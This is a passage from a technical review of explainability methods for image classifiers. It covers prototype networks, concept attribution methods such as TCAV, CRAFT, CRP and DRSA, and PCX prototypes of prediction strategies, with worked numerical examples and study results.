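| Correct predictions | 50% | 43.3% |
| "No idea" | 8% | 23.3% |

Random guessing among the five options would give 40 percent, so neither result is impressive. Most of the difference seems to come from the "no idea" answers. Among people who made a prediction, about 54 percent were right with ProtoTEx's examples and about 56 percent with random ones. The explanations apparently made people more willing to answer without making them more accurate. Participants did better when the model was right (57 percent) than when it was wrong (43 percent), perhaps because many judged the sentence for themselves.

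In the related task, participants had to decide whether a sentence was propaganda. They were right 59 percent of the time without help. When they saw the model's answer and its explanation, their accuracy rose to 84 percent on sentences the model had classified correctly but fell to 26 percent on those it had misclassified, so the explanations did not enable them to notice the model's mistakes.

### Similar to the network but not to people

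"This looks like that" is a good explanation only if the network's measure of similarity matches people's. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) used ProtoPNet to show that two patches can be close together in the network's latent space without sharing anything a person would recognize, and that patches that look alike to a person can be far apart in that space.

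In the first experiment, the researchers took bird photographs that the network classified correctly and added noise designed to move a prototype's match to a different place in the image. The noise was too faint for people to see, changing each color value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one case, a prototypical head that had first matched the bird's head instead matched its stomach after the change, with even higher similarity. The researchers tried this on 200 photographs, using the five best-matching prototypes for each, and moved at least one match in 99.5 percent of the photographs for one network and 93.0 percent for another. Training the networks to resist such noise reduced these figures to 34.0 and 27.0 percent, but also lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

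Such noise has to be added deliberately, and carefully designed noise can mislead most neural networks. The second experiment is more worrying because it tests a problem that could arise in practice. The researchers compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. Three networks trained on the resulting collection correctly classified 80 to 82 percent of test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45 to 50 percent of the originals, which look almost the same to people. The networks had learned to rely on traces of the compression. Their explanations did not reveal this, and still showed one bird's head matched with another's.

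This is a diffuse shortcut, which a picture of the matched region can't show. The explanation was faithful in that the similarity score did determine the answer, but people have to guess from the pictures what the score measures. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) gives the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think that the color matters when the model relies on the shape. In ProtoPNet, a match may also depend on pixels outside the highlighted box, because patch features in deep networks cover large, overlapping areas of the image, as Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Deep Prototype Learning*. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a test for this, which changes only the pixels outside the box and measures how much the similarity falls.

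Studies with people suggest the mismatch is common even in ordinary images. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people judged 1,984 pairs of prototypes and matched regions. They considered the two conceptually close in 40.41 percent of cases for ProtoPNet and 42.98 percent for the best method in the comparison. *HIVE* (2021) found a correlation of only 0.06 between people's ratings and the similarity scores of ProtoTree, a related network that arranges its prototypes in a decision tree.

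Hoffmann and colleagues warned that the problem is more serious in medicine, because a wrong match between two X-rays is much harder to notice than one between a head and a stomach. Researchers rarely check for it. Of the 101 studies using prototypes in medical imaging that Le and colleagues analyzed, only 26 provide explicit explanations by parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful.

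### Removing parts that match the wrong thing

One reply to the objection is that visible prototypes at least let people find and correct some errors. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for this called ProtoPDebug. It displays each prototypical part with the training images that match it best. If a person marks a match as invalid, the method cuts out the matching region and adds it to a list of forbidden concepts. Further training then penalizes parts that respond to anything on the list. People can also mark good parts that the network should keep.

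The researchers added colored squares to the training photographs of three of five bird species, using a different color for each. The test photographs had no squares, and the ordinary ProtoPNet did much worse on them than a network trained on clean photographs. With a single marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug closed this gap. A competing method did not, even when it had a mask of the relevant pixels for every training image.

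Real backgrounds were harder to deal with. After the researchers ruled out the tree branches behind one species, the network learned to use a chain that also appeared in pictures of that species, so they needed a second round of corrections. The largest improvement was in recognizing COVID-19 on chest X-rays. On X-rays from collections not used in training, the F1 score rose from 0.26 to 0.54, which is still low. The method also depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, so it would probably not have helped with the compressed photographs.

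### How many matches guarantee an answer

ProtoPNet usually displays only the best matches, although many others affect the score. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how many matches an explanation must list to guarantee the network's prediction. They illustrate the problem with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins.

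| Prototypical part | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity, image 1 | Similarity, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back, white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |
| Score for emperor | | | 47 | 137 |
| Score for royal | | | 115 | 115 |

The royal beak is the best match in both images, with a similarity of 8. But the network classifies the first bird as a royal penguin and the second as an emperor penguin, so "because of the royal beak" does not explain the first classification.

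An *abductive latent explanation* is a list of facts about an image's inner representation that is sufficient to guarantee the answer. For an image *v* that the network assigns to class *c*, a list *E* qualifies if

$$\forall x: \quad \phi_E\big(f(x), f(v)\big) \;\Rightarrow\; \kappa(x) = c$$

Here *f* gives the inner representation of an image, *κ* gives the network's answer, and *φ<sub>E</sub>* means that the facts in *E* hold for *x* as they do for *v*. Every image that fits the facts in *E* must get the same answer.

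The simplest way to build such a list is to add matches from highest to lowest similarity. The similarity of any unlisted match then can't be higher than the lowest one listed. If the list for the first penguin contains only the royal beak, all other similarities could be anywhere from 0 to 8, and the emperor penguin could win by 216 to 120. Adding the emperor neck patch, at 3, limits the remaining three similarities to at most 3. Even in the worst case, the royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81, so two matches are enough. The neck patch is evidence against the answer, but it is needed in the explanation because it limits the unlisted similarities.

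Real networks need much longer lists. For ProtoPNet, Soria and colleagues found that the list needed an average of 8.8 matches for handwritten digits, 24.9 for car models and 239.3 for birds. The ten best matches were usually not enough, except for the digits. Wrong answers tended to need longer lists than correct ones (352 and 217 matches for birds), so a long list might be a sign of error. They concluded that their results weaken the claim that such networks are interpretable, since few people would read hundreds of matches.

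The length of the list depends heavily on how the network is built. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other types of network in *Beyond L2*. For bird photographs, ProtoPNet needed 314 matches on average in this test. PIP-Net, whose weights are never negative and mostly zero, needed only 18, though the number varied widely between images. The two networks were about equally accurate, at 83.9 and 82.7 percent. But even a short list only guarantees that the similarity scores lead to the answer, so it would be just as valid if one of the matches paired a head with a stomach.

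## Splitting a single prediction into concepts, 2018 to 2026

Most networks in use don't have prototypes built in, so since 2018 researchers have looked for ways to divide an ordinary network's prediction among the concepts it already computes. This division gives each image a concept relevance vector, and later methods group these vectors into sub-strategies. For each method, researchers first have to decide which neurons, directions or subspaces count as concepts.

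### Testing a concept that someone has named

The simplest solution is to let a person name the concept. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) did this with concept activation vectors (CAVs) and a test called TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter for "zebra", a user runs a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped pictures.

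Let *f*(*x*) be the layer's activations for image *x*, *h* the function that turns them into the class score, and *v* the CAV, scaled to a length of 1. The sensitivity of the class score to the concept is

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

*S* measures how fast the class score rises as the activations move a little in the direction of "striped". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

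Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts whose scores did not differ significantly from 0.5. This removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for "zebra".

They tested the method on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, such as a picture of a cab with the word "cab" at the bottom. They trained four networks, varying how often the captions were wrong, and then tested them on pictures without captions to see which networks relied on the captions. For cabs, all four relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, what mattered more varied by network. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Heatmaps were much less useful. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps from two of the networks correctly judged whether the picture or the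 caption mattered more only 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent.

But TCAV can't divide up a single prediction, because sensitivity measures how the output would change if an image had slightly more of a concept, not how much the concept contributed. In the invented X-ray network from the background section, the pacemaker channel had a weight of 1.00 to "enlarged heart", so the sensitivity to that channel is 1.00 for every X-ray, even those without a pacemaker, where the channel contributes zero. Sensitivities to several concepts also don't add up to the output, partly because the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, overlap.

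Like average relevance, the TCAV score for a whole class hides sub-strategies. Suppose one X-ray model combines the heart outline and the pacemaker in every image, while another relies on only one of them in each image. Both models can have a TCAV score of 1 for both concepts, as long as they add the concepts up with positive weights.

### Finding concepts without labels

A person can only test concepts that come to mind. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extracted concepts from the activations instead. They started with all the images that a network assigns to a class, including those it gets wrong, since they wanted to explain the network and not the labels. They cut these images into crops and recorded each channel's average activation for each crop. This gives a matrix *A* with one row per crop and one column per channel, which *non-negative matrix factorization* (NMF) approximates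 by a product of two smaller matrices:

$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0, \; W \ge 0}{\arg\min} \; \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of *W*<sup>⊤</sup> is a concept, written as a list of channel activations, and *U* contains the amount of each concept in each crop. No entry can be negative, so concepts can only add to each other, which tends to make them recognizable parts of objects.

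A small invented example has three crops of chain saw pictures, three channels and two concepts:

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 3 & 6 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{U} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}}_{W^\top}$$

The concept "saw blade" activates channels 1 and 2, and "vegetation" activates channels 2 and 3. The first crop shows only the blade, the second shows only vegetation, and the third has one unit of blade and two of vegetation. Channel 2 is active in all three crops, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

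The factorization is exact in this example but only approximate with real activations. It is also generally not unique. If the first crop were missing, the other two could equally well be factored into "vegetation" (0, 1, 3) and "blade among leaves" (2, 3, 6). The concepts the method finds therefore depend partly on which crops it gets.

To measure how much each concept matters, Fel and colleagues multiplied the amounts in *U* by random factors between 0 and 1 and recorded how the output *Y* varied. The *total Sobol index* of concept *i* is

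$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where *M*<sub>∼*i*</sub> stands for the factors of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variation that remains, on average, when those factors are held constant. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to an output and simply add up, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of a contribution. The indices are useful for ranking a class's concepts, but they are not shares of the output.

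CRAFT can explain mistakes that a heatmap does not explain. A network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. According to CRAFT, the two most influential concepts were dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

The researchers also tested whether people could predict a model's answers after studying some of its predictions with explanations. For a biased model that distinguishes huskies from wolves, participants were right 91 to 97 percent of the time with CRAFT, 78 to 86 percent with the best heatmaps, and 56 to 66 percent with no explanation, depending on the session. For a model that classifies leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmaps. For one that distinguishes red foxes from kit foxes, participants did worse with CRAFT than with no explanation.

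NMF doesn't always produce a concept that matches a known bias. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, applied it to networks that had learned biases from two standard benchmarks. In the first, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and NMF reliably found a concept consisting mostly of background. In the second, a collection of celebrity portraits, hair color correlates with gender. The concepts their method flagged as biased had an average correlation of only 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.39 with background in the bird pictures. Suppressing the flagged concepts still raised accuracy by up to 10.4 percentage points for the group of portraits with the lowest accuracy, so the network relied on these concepts even though they didn't simply represent gender.

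### Following the relevance of one channel

Sobol indices rank concepts for a class, but a concept relevance vector needs each concept's share of one particular output. LRP computes such shares for every channel, but an ordinary heatmap merges them. Achtibat and colleagues keep them apart with *Concept Relevance Propagation* (CRP), which treats each channel as a concept and only lets the relevance of chosen channels pass further down:

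$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} \cdot \delta_j \cdot R_j$$

This is the LRP rule without the stabilizer ε and with an added factor *δ<sub>j</sub>*, which is 1 if neuron *j* belongs to a chosen channel and 0 otherwise. In the invented X-ray example, the heart outline contributed 2.5 to the output of 4.0, the pacemaker 1.0 and the ribs 0.5. To get a heatmap of the pacemaker alone, one sets the other two scores to zero and continues the backward pass. The pixel scores then add up to 1.0, and the three channels' heatmaps add up to the ordinary heatmap.

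The ordinary heatmap for a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, highlighted mainly the bird's head. CRP showed that the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of its body, followed by features such as a red spot and black eyes. Choosing channels in several layers at once also shows how a concept is composed. For a picture of a bee-eater, a channel for "animal on branch" depended on channels in the layer below for horizontal pieces of wood and colorful feathers.

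Researchers usually name a channel by looking at the images that activate it most. Because a highly active channel can be irrelevant to the answer, Achtibat and colleagues instead select the images in which the channel has the highest relevance. For the watermark on the picture of a safe, the images with the highest activation suggested that the channels respond to white strokes of any kind. The images with the highest relevance showed that the network uses these channels mainly to detect writing. The researchers also looked up the classes for which one of these channels was most relevant, and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers.

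They also tested whether CRP helps people recognize a bias. They trained two networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image, and asked people whether the border had influenced a prediction. Each method had 25 participants.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 74.9% | 52.6% |
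| Integrated Gradients (heatmap) | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Participants who used CRP were clearly the most accurate, but they still wrongly blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had no influence. Participants rated CRP the least clear of the five methods tested. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident but did barely better than chance.

### Rotating the axes toward what the network uses

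CRP inherits the weaknesses of single channels, redundancy and polysemanticity. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, searched for better axes. Their method inserts a virtual layer that rotates the activations with an orthogonal matrix *U* and then rotates them back, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Between these two steps, each block *U<sub>k</sub>* of the matrix gives the coordinates in one subspace, and the relevance of this subspace is

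$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c), \qquad c_j = \frac{R_j}{a_j}$$

Here *a* is the vector of activations. The context vector *c* contains each neuron's relevance per unit of activation, which measures how strongly the output responds to that neuron. A subspace has high relevance if it contains a lot of activation and the output responds to it.

In the earlier ruler example with two neurons, the ruler direction is (0.6, 0.8). In one picture, the neurons have activations of 5 and 1.25 and relevance scores of 6 and 2, so *c* is (1.2, 1.6). The table shows how the total relevance of 8 divides along different pairs of perpendicular axes.

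| First axis | Relevance of first axis | Relevance of second axis |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron (1, 0) | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Ruler direction (0.60, 0.80) | 8.00 | 0.00 |
| Halfway between the neurons (0.71, 0.71) | 8.75 | −0.75 |
| Most relevant direction (0.83, 0.55) | 9.15 | −1.15 |

Each pair adds up to 8 and reproduces the activations exactly, so choosing between them requires a criterion beyond conservation and exact reconstruction.

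Chormai and colleagues proposed two criteria. *Principal relevant component analysis* (PRCA) looks for the subspace with the highest average relevance over the images of a class:

$$\max_U \; \mathbb{E}\left[(U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad U^\top U = I$$

The solution consists of the eigenvectors of 𝔼[*ac*<sup>⊤</sup> + *ca*<sup>⊤</sup>] with the largest eigenvalues. Replacing *c* with *a* gives a version of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds directions in which the activations are large. Unlike PRCA, PCA may select a direction that has no effect on the output.

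To test PRCA, the researchers computed heatmaps from a single direction and removed image patches in order of relevance. A lower score means the output fell faster. For the VGG16 network with LRP, PRCA scored 5.36, the most relevant channel 7.67, PCA 7.92 and a random direction 9.28. PRCA did best among these in all six combinations of network and attribution method. In two combinations, including VGG16 with LRP, it also did better than the full heatmap, which scored 5.97 there. The researchers suggest that the full activations include some evidence against the class, like the negative entries in the table, and that this evidence hides mildly relevant features.

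A single direction still merges all the reasons for an answer. *Disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA) therefore divides the whole activation space into *K* subspaces. Let *R*<sup>+</sup><sub>*k,n*</sub> be the relevance of subspace *k* for example *n*, with negative values set to zero. DRSA looks for the orthogonal matrix that maximizes

$$\left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sqrt{M_k} \right)^2, \qquad M_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(R^+_{k,n}\right)^2}$$

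Squaring the relevance rewards subspaces that are very relevant for some examples, and the square root in the outer sum rewards an even distribution among the subspaces. Suppose there are two subspaces and two images, and each image has a relevance of 4. If both subspaces get 2 from each image, the objective is 2. If each subspace gets all the relevance of a different image, the objective is 2.83. If one subspace gets everything, it is 1. There is no formula for the best matrix, so the search starts from a random one and improves it step by step. The user has to choose *K*.

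For a picture labeled "basketball", DRSA with four subspaces separated the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. All four contribute to the same prediction, so they are closer to concepts than to different ways of reaching the answer, though Chormai and colleagues call them sub-strategies.

To compare DRSA with other ways of forming four groups, they removed the image patches that each group's heatmap ranked highest. For VGG16 with LRP, DRSA scored 2.81 (lower is better), compared with 3.20 for a version that ignores how the output responds and 4.07 for random subspaces. DRSA had the best score in five of the six combinations and tied in the sixth. However, the test rewards concepts that occupy different parts of an image, so it is a poor measure of how well DRSA separates concepts such as an object's color and shape.

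The researchers also applied DRSA to the class "carton", where Anders and colleagues had found Chinese characters across many pictures. One of the four subspaces responded to the characters. Its relevance distinguished pictures with the characters from those without, with an AUC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters. When the researchers added the characters to a quarter of the pictures from four similar classes, the network's accuracy fell from about 82 to 76 percent. Subtracting the subspace's excess relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8, but needed examples with artificial watermarks.

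### Defining concepts in the input

CRAFT, CRP and DRSA all require a person to guess from examples what an internal feature means. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* that this explains one opaque thing in terms of another, and that features are hard to compare between networks. Their method, DictXAI, defines concepts as patterns in the input, such as strokes in an image or waves in a heart signal. These patterns form a *dictionary*, which can come from training data, a formula or laboratory measurements.

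The method first describes an input *x* as a mixture of a few patterns **d**<sub>j</sub> by solving

$$\min_\alpha \; \frac{1}{2} \Big\lVert \sum_{j=1}^{K} \alpha_j \mathbf{d}_j - x \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{K} |\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalizes differences from the input, and the second keeps most of the amounts *α<sub>j</sub>* at zero. Whatever the mixture fails to reproduce becomes an extra pattern, so the network still receives the original input. LRP then runs down to the pixels as usual, and the patterns share each pixel's relevance in proportion to how much they contribute to the pixel's brightness. For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 1.0 and a relevance of 2. If a digit stroke contributes 0.7 of the brightness, a watermark 0.2 and the extra pattern 0.1, their shares of the relevance are 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

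Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added a watermark to every training image of a 6 and trained five copies of a small network. In three versions of the experiment, the watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line in varying places or a small signature. To imitate a person who recognizes the watermark, they ranked the patterns by how much their heatmaps overlapped with a mask of its position. They then removed the top patterns from the training images, retrained the network and tested it on images in which the watermark was equally common for all digits.

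At the best setting, accuracy for the stripe was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network retrained on clean images, and accuracy for the other two watermarks was within 0.2 points. This required removing only 1.0 to 5.8 percent of the patterns. Removing pixels by LRP relevance worked less well, and methods based on Fourier or wavelet patterns did not improve on the original network for the stripe or the dotted line.

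Changing the data prevents networks trained on them later from learning the watermark again. But the mask already marked where the watermark was, which is the hardest part of the task, so the experiment shows that DictXAI can cleanly remove a known artifact, not that it can discover one. The researchers left out CRP and TCAV because they can't remove a concept from the input, so the results don't show which approach explains a network better.

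A second experiment is stronger evidence that the explanations describe how the network works. The network classified electrocardiograms by whether the QRS complex, the spike in each heartbeat, was narrow or wide. With a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, DictXAI indicated that the network mainly detects wide spikes and outputs "narrow" when it finds none. If so, noise that obscures the spikes should shift the output toward "narrow", even for patients with wide ones. Moderate noise had this effect, but very strong noise reversed it.

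Defining concepts in the input has drawbacks. DictXAI needs inputs of a fixed size, so it can't yet handle raw text or images of varying sizes. The number of patterns needed to cover fine details can grow exponentially with the size of the input. Patterns that are easier to interpret can also fit the data less well. For the digits, about 10,000 patterns generated from a formula, each with a known angle, size and position, had nearly twice the reconstruction error of 800 learned ones, whose meaning people again have to work out by looking. Relevance scores for strokes or waves also don't show how the network combines them into something like "fur", which can take many forms in the pixels.

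### The same prediction in different bases

A set of concepts used to describe activations or inputs is called a *basis*, or a *dictionary* if it may be *overcomplete*, meaning that it contains more concepts than there are dimensions. The methods have different trade-offs.

| Method | Concepts | Reconstruction | Geometry | Source of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Named directions | None | May overlap | A person names them in advance |
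| CRAFT | NMF parts | Approximate | May overlap | Example crops |
| CRP | Single channels | Exact | Orthogonal | Examples chosen by relevance |
| DRSA | Rotated subspaces | Exact | Orthogonal | Heatmaps and examples |
| DictXAI | Input patterns | Exact, with a remainder | Often overcomplete | Known in advance, or examples if learned |

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that several methods for discovering concepts solve the same problem, *A* ≈ *UW*<sup>⊤</sup>, under different constraints. K-means clustering allows only one concept per crop, PCA requires perpendicular directions, and NMF forbids negative numbers. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) extends this view to networks trained on labeled concepts.

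On the ResNet50 network, Fel and colleagues found that PCA had the lowest reconstruction error (0.54, where 0 is perfect), followed by NMF (0.57) and K-means (0.66). But PCA's directions changed the most when the researchers used different subsets of the images. PCA can also miss a concept present in every image of a class, such as a dog's head, because it finds directions of variation. NMF was a compromise, with an error close to PCA's and much more stable concepts. All three errors are large, so explanations based on these concepts leave out much of what the layer contains.

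Overcomplete dictionaries can represent more concepts than there are neurons, but they allow many descriptions of the same activations. In the ruler example, the activations (5, 1.25) could be 5 units of the first neuron and 1.25 of the second, or about 4.06 units of the first neuron and 1.56 of the ruler direction. A rule that favors small totals would pick the second description. Learned dictionaries can also vary from one training run to the next. Sparse autoencoders learn large dictionaries of this kind. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured an average similarity of only about 0.5 between sparse autoencoder runs that were identical except for the random seed.

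The choice of basis can change how many sub-strategies a model seems to have. If a second photograph of skin activates the two neurons at 1.67 and 3.75, with the same context vector as before, their relevance scores are 2 and 6, the reverse of the first photograph's scores. Someone who groups predictions by neurons might therefore count two sub-strategies. Both photographs have a relevance of 8 along the ruler direction, so grouping by that direction gives only one.

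## Prototypes of whole prediction strategies, 2023 to 2026

Dividing predictions among concepts produces more relevance scores than anyone can read. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so a layer with 512 channels yields about 665,000 scores for that class alone. In 2023, two groups of researchers developed ways to summarize these scores, much as SpRAy had summarized heatmaps.

In their comparison of PCA, NMF and K-means, Fel and colleagues plotted all the images of a class so that those with similar concept scores were close together. They colored each image by its most important concept, which was the texture of the peel for 90 percent of the "lemon" images. They also calculated the network's accuracy on images with the same top concept. It was only 40 percent when that concept was a pile of round, yellow objects. The plot also helped to explain errors. The network had classified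 an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because it was shaped like a lemon wedge.

However, sorting images by their top concept discards most of the information. It separates two images with scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), although the scores are nearly identical, and groups (0.51, 0.49) with (0.95, 0.05). Dreyer and colleagues instead grouped the complete score vectors. Their method, *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* (PCX), represents each group by a typical vector, called its prototype.

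### From relevance vectors to prototypes

PCX starts with the training images of one class. For each image, LRP computes the relevance of every channel in a chosen layer for that class's output. The method adds up each channel's relevance over all positions, then divides each score by the sum of all the absolute scores:

$$\nu_c = \frac{R_c}{\sum_j |R_j|}$$

The X-ray vector (2.5, 1.0, 0.5) from the background section becomes (0.625, 0.25, 0.125). Doubling every score would give the same result, so PCX compares the kinds of evidence the predictions use, regardless of its overall strength. Evidence against the class keeps its negative sign.

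The second step fits a *Gaussian mixture* to the vectors of class *k*. This is a sum of several bell-shaped distributions:

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, p_i^k(\nu), \qquad \lambda_i^k \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i^k = 1$$

$$p_i^k(\nu) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{n/2} \det(\Sigma_i^k)^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2} (\nu - \mu_i^k)^\top (\Sigma_i^k)^{-1} (\nu - \mu_i^k)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of concepts. Each component *i* has a center *μ*, a weight *λ*, and a covariance matrix *Σ*. The weight is roughly the share of the class's predictions that belong to the component. The matrix describes how much each concept's relevance varies within the component and which concepts vary together.

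Nobody knows in advance which vector belongs to which component. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximization, therefore alternates between two steps, as scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* explains in the documentation of a widely used software library. It begins with a rough guess, often from k-means. It then calculates the probability *r* that each vector *j* came from each component *i*, and uses these probabilities to update the components. For the centers, the steps are

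$$r_{ji} = \frac{\lambda_i \, p_i(\nu_j)}{\sum_m \lambda_m \, p_m(\nu_j)}, \qquad \mu_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j r_{ji} \, \nu_j}{\sum_j r_{ji}}$$

The weights and covariances change similarly. The process always converges, but only to a local optimum, so a different initial guess may lead to different prototypes.

The center of each component is a prototype. Because this average seldom matches a real image exactly, PCX shows the training images whose vectors are closest to it. PCX also lists the prototype's most relevant concepts, which people interpret using the example images and heatmaps from CRP.

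For a new prediction, PCX calculates how typical it is of the class, and which prototype it fits best:

$$L^k(\nu) = \log p^k(\nu), \qquad \rho^*(\nu) = \underset{k,\,i}{\arg\max} \; \log p_i^k(\nu)$$

SpRAy has no equivalent of this step. Its groups come from a graph that links a fixed set of heatmaps, so adding an image means rebuilding the graph.

The last step subtracts the prototype from the new vector:

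$$\Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

Positive entries mark concepts that the prediction uses more than the prototype does, and negative entries mark concepts that it uses less. Fraunhofer HHI, the institute that developed PCX, says in its summary *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* that many other methods show only which features are present, not which are missing.

Dreyer and colleagues compared a photograph of a flamingo with its closest prototype, which represents flamingos standing in water. Feathers had 0.3 percentage points more relevance in the photograph than in the prototype. Water had 2.0 points more because there was a lot of it behind the bird, and red color had 3.0 points less because the bird was unusually pale. In the photograph, feathers had 4.6 percent of the total relevance, water 4.3 percent and red color 1.3 percent. These add up to only about a tenth of the total,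 so even a prediction with an easily readable explanation uses many channels that the explanation leaves out.

### A watermark strategy hidden in an average

An invented class of bird photographs shows how the calculation works. The network uses only three concepts, and the mixture has two components.

| | Plumage | Water | Watermark | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
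| Prototype 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Class average | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.22 | |
| New photograph | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | |

In a fifth of the photographs, the network relies mainly on the watermark. The second prototype represents this strategy, but the class average barely shows it. The average suggests that the network recognizes the birds mainly by their plumage and relies slightly on the water and the watermark, which is a fair description of the first prototype.

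Suppose that every concept has a variance of 0.01 in both groups and that the concepts vary independently. (This is a simplification, since shares that add up to 1 can't be fully independent.) The log density then depends only on the squared distance to the prototype:

$$\log p_i(\nu) = -\frac{\lVert \nu - \mu_i \rVert^2}{2 \times 0.01} - \frac{3}{2} \log(2\pi \times 0.01) \approx 4.15 - 50 \, \lVert \nu - \mu_i \rVert^2$$

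The new photograph's squared distance to the first prototype is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.42, and its squared distance to the second is 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. The log densities are therefore −16.85 and 3.15. The second prototype fits better, since its log density is higher by 20, which makes its density almost 500 million times as high.

The rule for choosing a prototype leaves out the weights, so it doesn't favor common strategies over rare ones. Including them would reduce the difference here from 20 to 18.6. It would change the choice only in borderline cases, because the boundary would move from the midpoint to 52 percent of the way from the first prototype to the second.

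The photograph differs from its closest prototype by (0.1, 0, −0.1), so the watermark appears underused even though it accounts for 60 percent of the relevance. The photograph differs from the first prototype by (−0.4, −0.1, 0.5), and by that comparison the watermark is heavily overused. The difference vector can therefore mislead anyone who hasn't checked whether the prototype is sound.

The class log-likelihood has the same limitation. It is 3.93 for a photograph that matches the first prototype exactly and 1.54 for the new photograph, a small difference. For a photograph that the network recognizes mainly by the water, with a vector of (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), it is −32.1. A search for outliers would find this last photograph but miss the watermark, because relying on it is normal for this network. Dreyer and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the prototypes as well as the outliers. A person's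 judgment of a prototype can then apply to every later prediction that PCX assigns to it.

With real data, the covariances matter as well. The exponent of the Gaussian contains the term

$$\delta = \Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta$$

which takes into account the combinations in which concepts usually occur. Suppose that feathers and red color both have a variance of 0.01 and tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If both are 0.1 above the prototype, *δ* is about 1.1. If feathers are 0.1 above and red color is 0.1 below, *δ* is 10. The distance to the prototype is the same in both cases, but the second combination is much more unusual.

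### Hens, eagles and cartons

Dreyer and colleagues applied PCX to three standard networks trained on ImageNet, usually with eight prototypes per class. Many of these prototypes correspond to obvious varieties of the object or its surroundings.

| Class | Network | What the prototypes show |
|---|---|---|
| Hen | EfficientNet-B0 | Brown, white and black hens |
| Ice bear | VGG16 | Bears on ice, in water and against a gray background |
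| Bald eagle | ResNet-18 | Eagles flying over water and sitting on branches |
| Buckeye | VGG16 | Chestnuts at different stages, some with a green hull |

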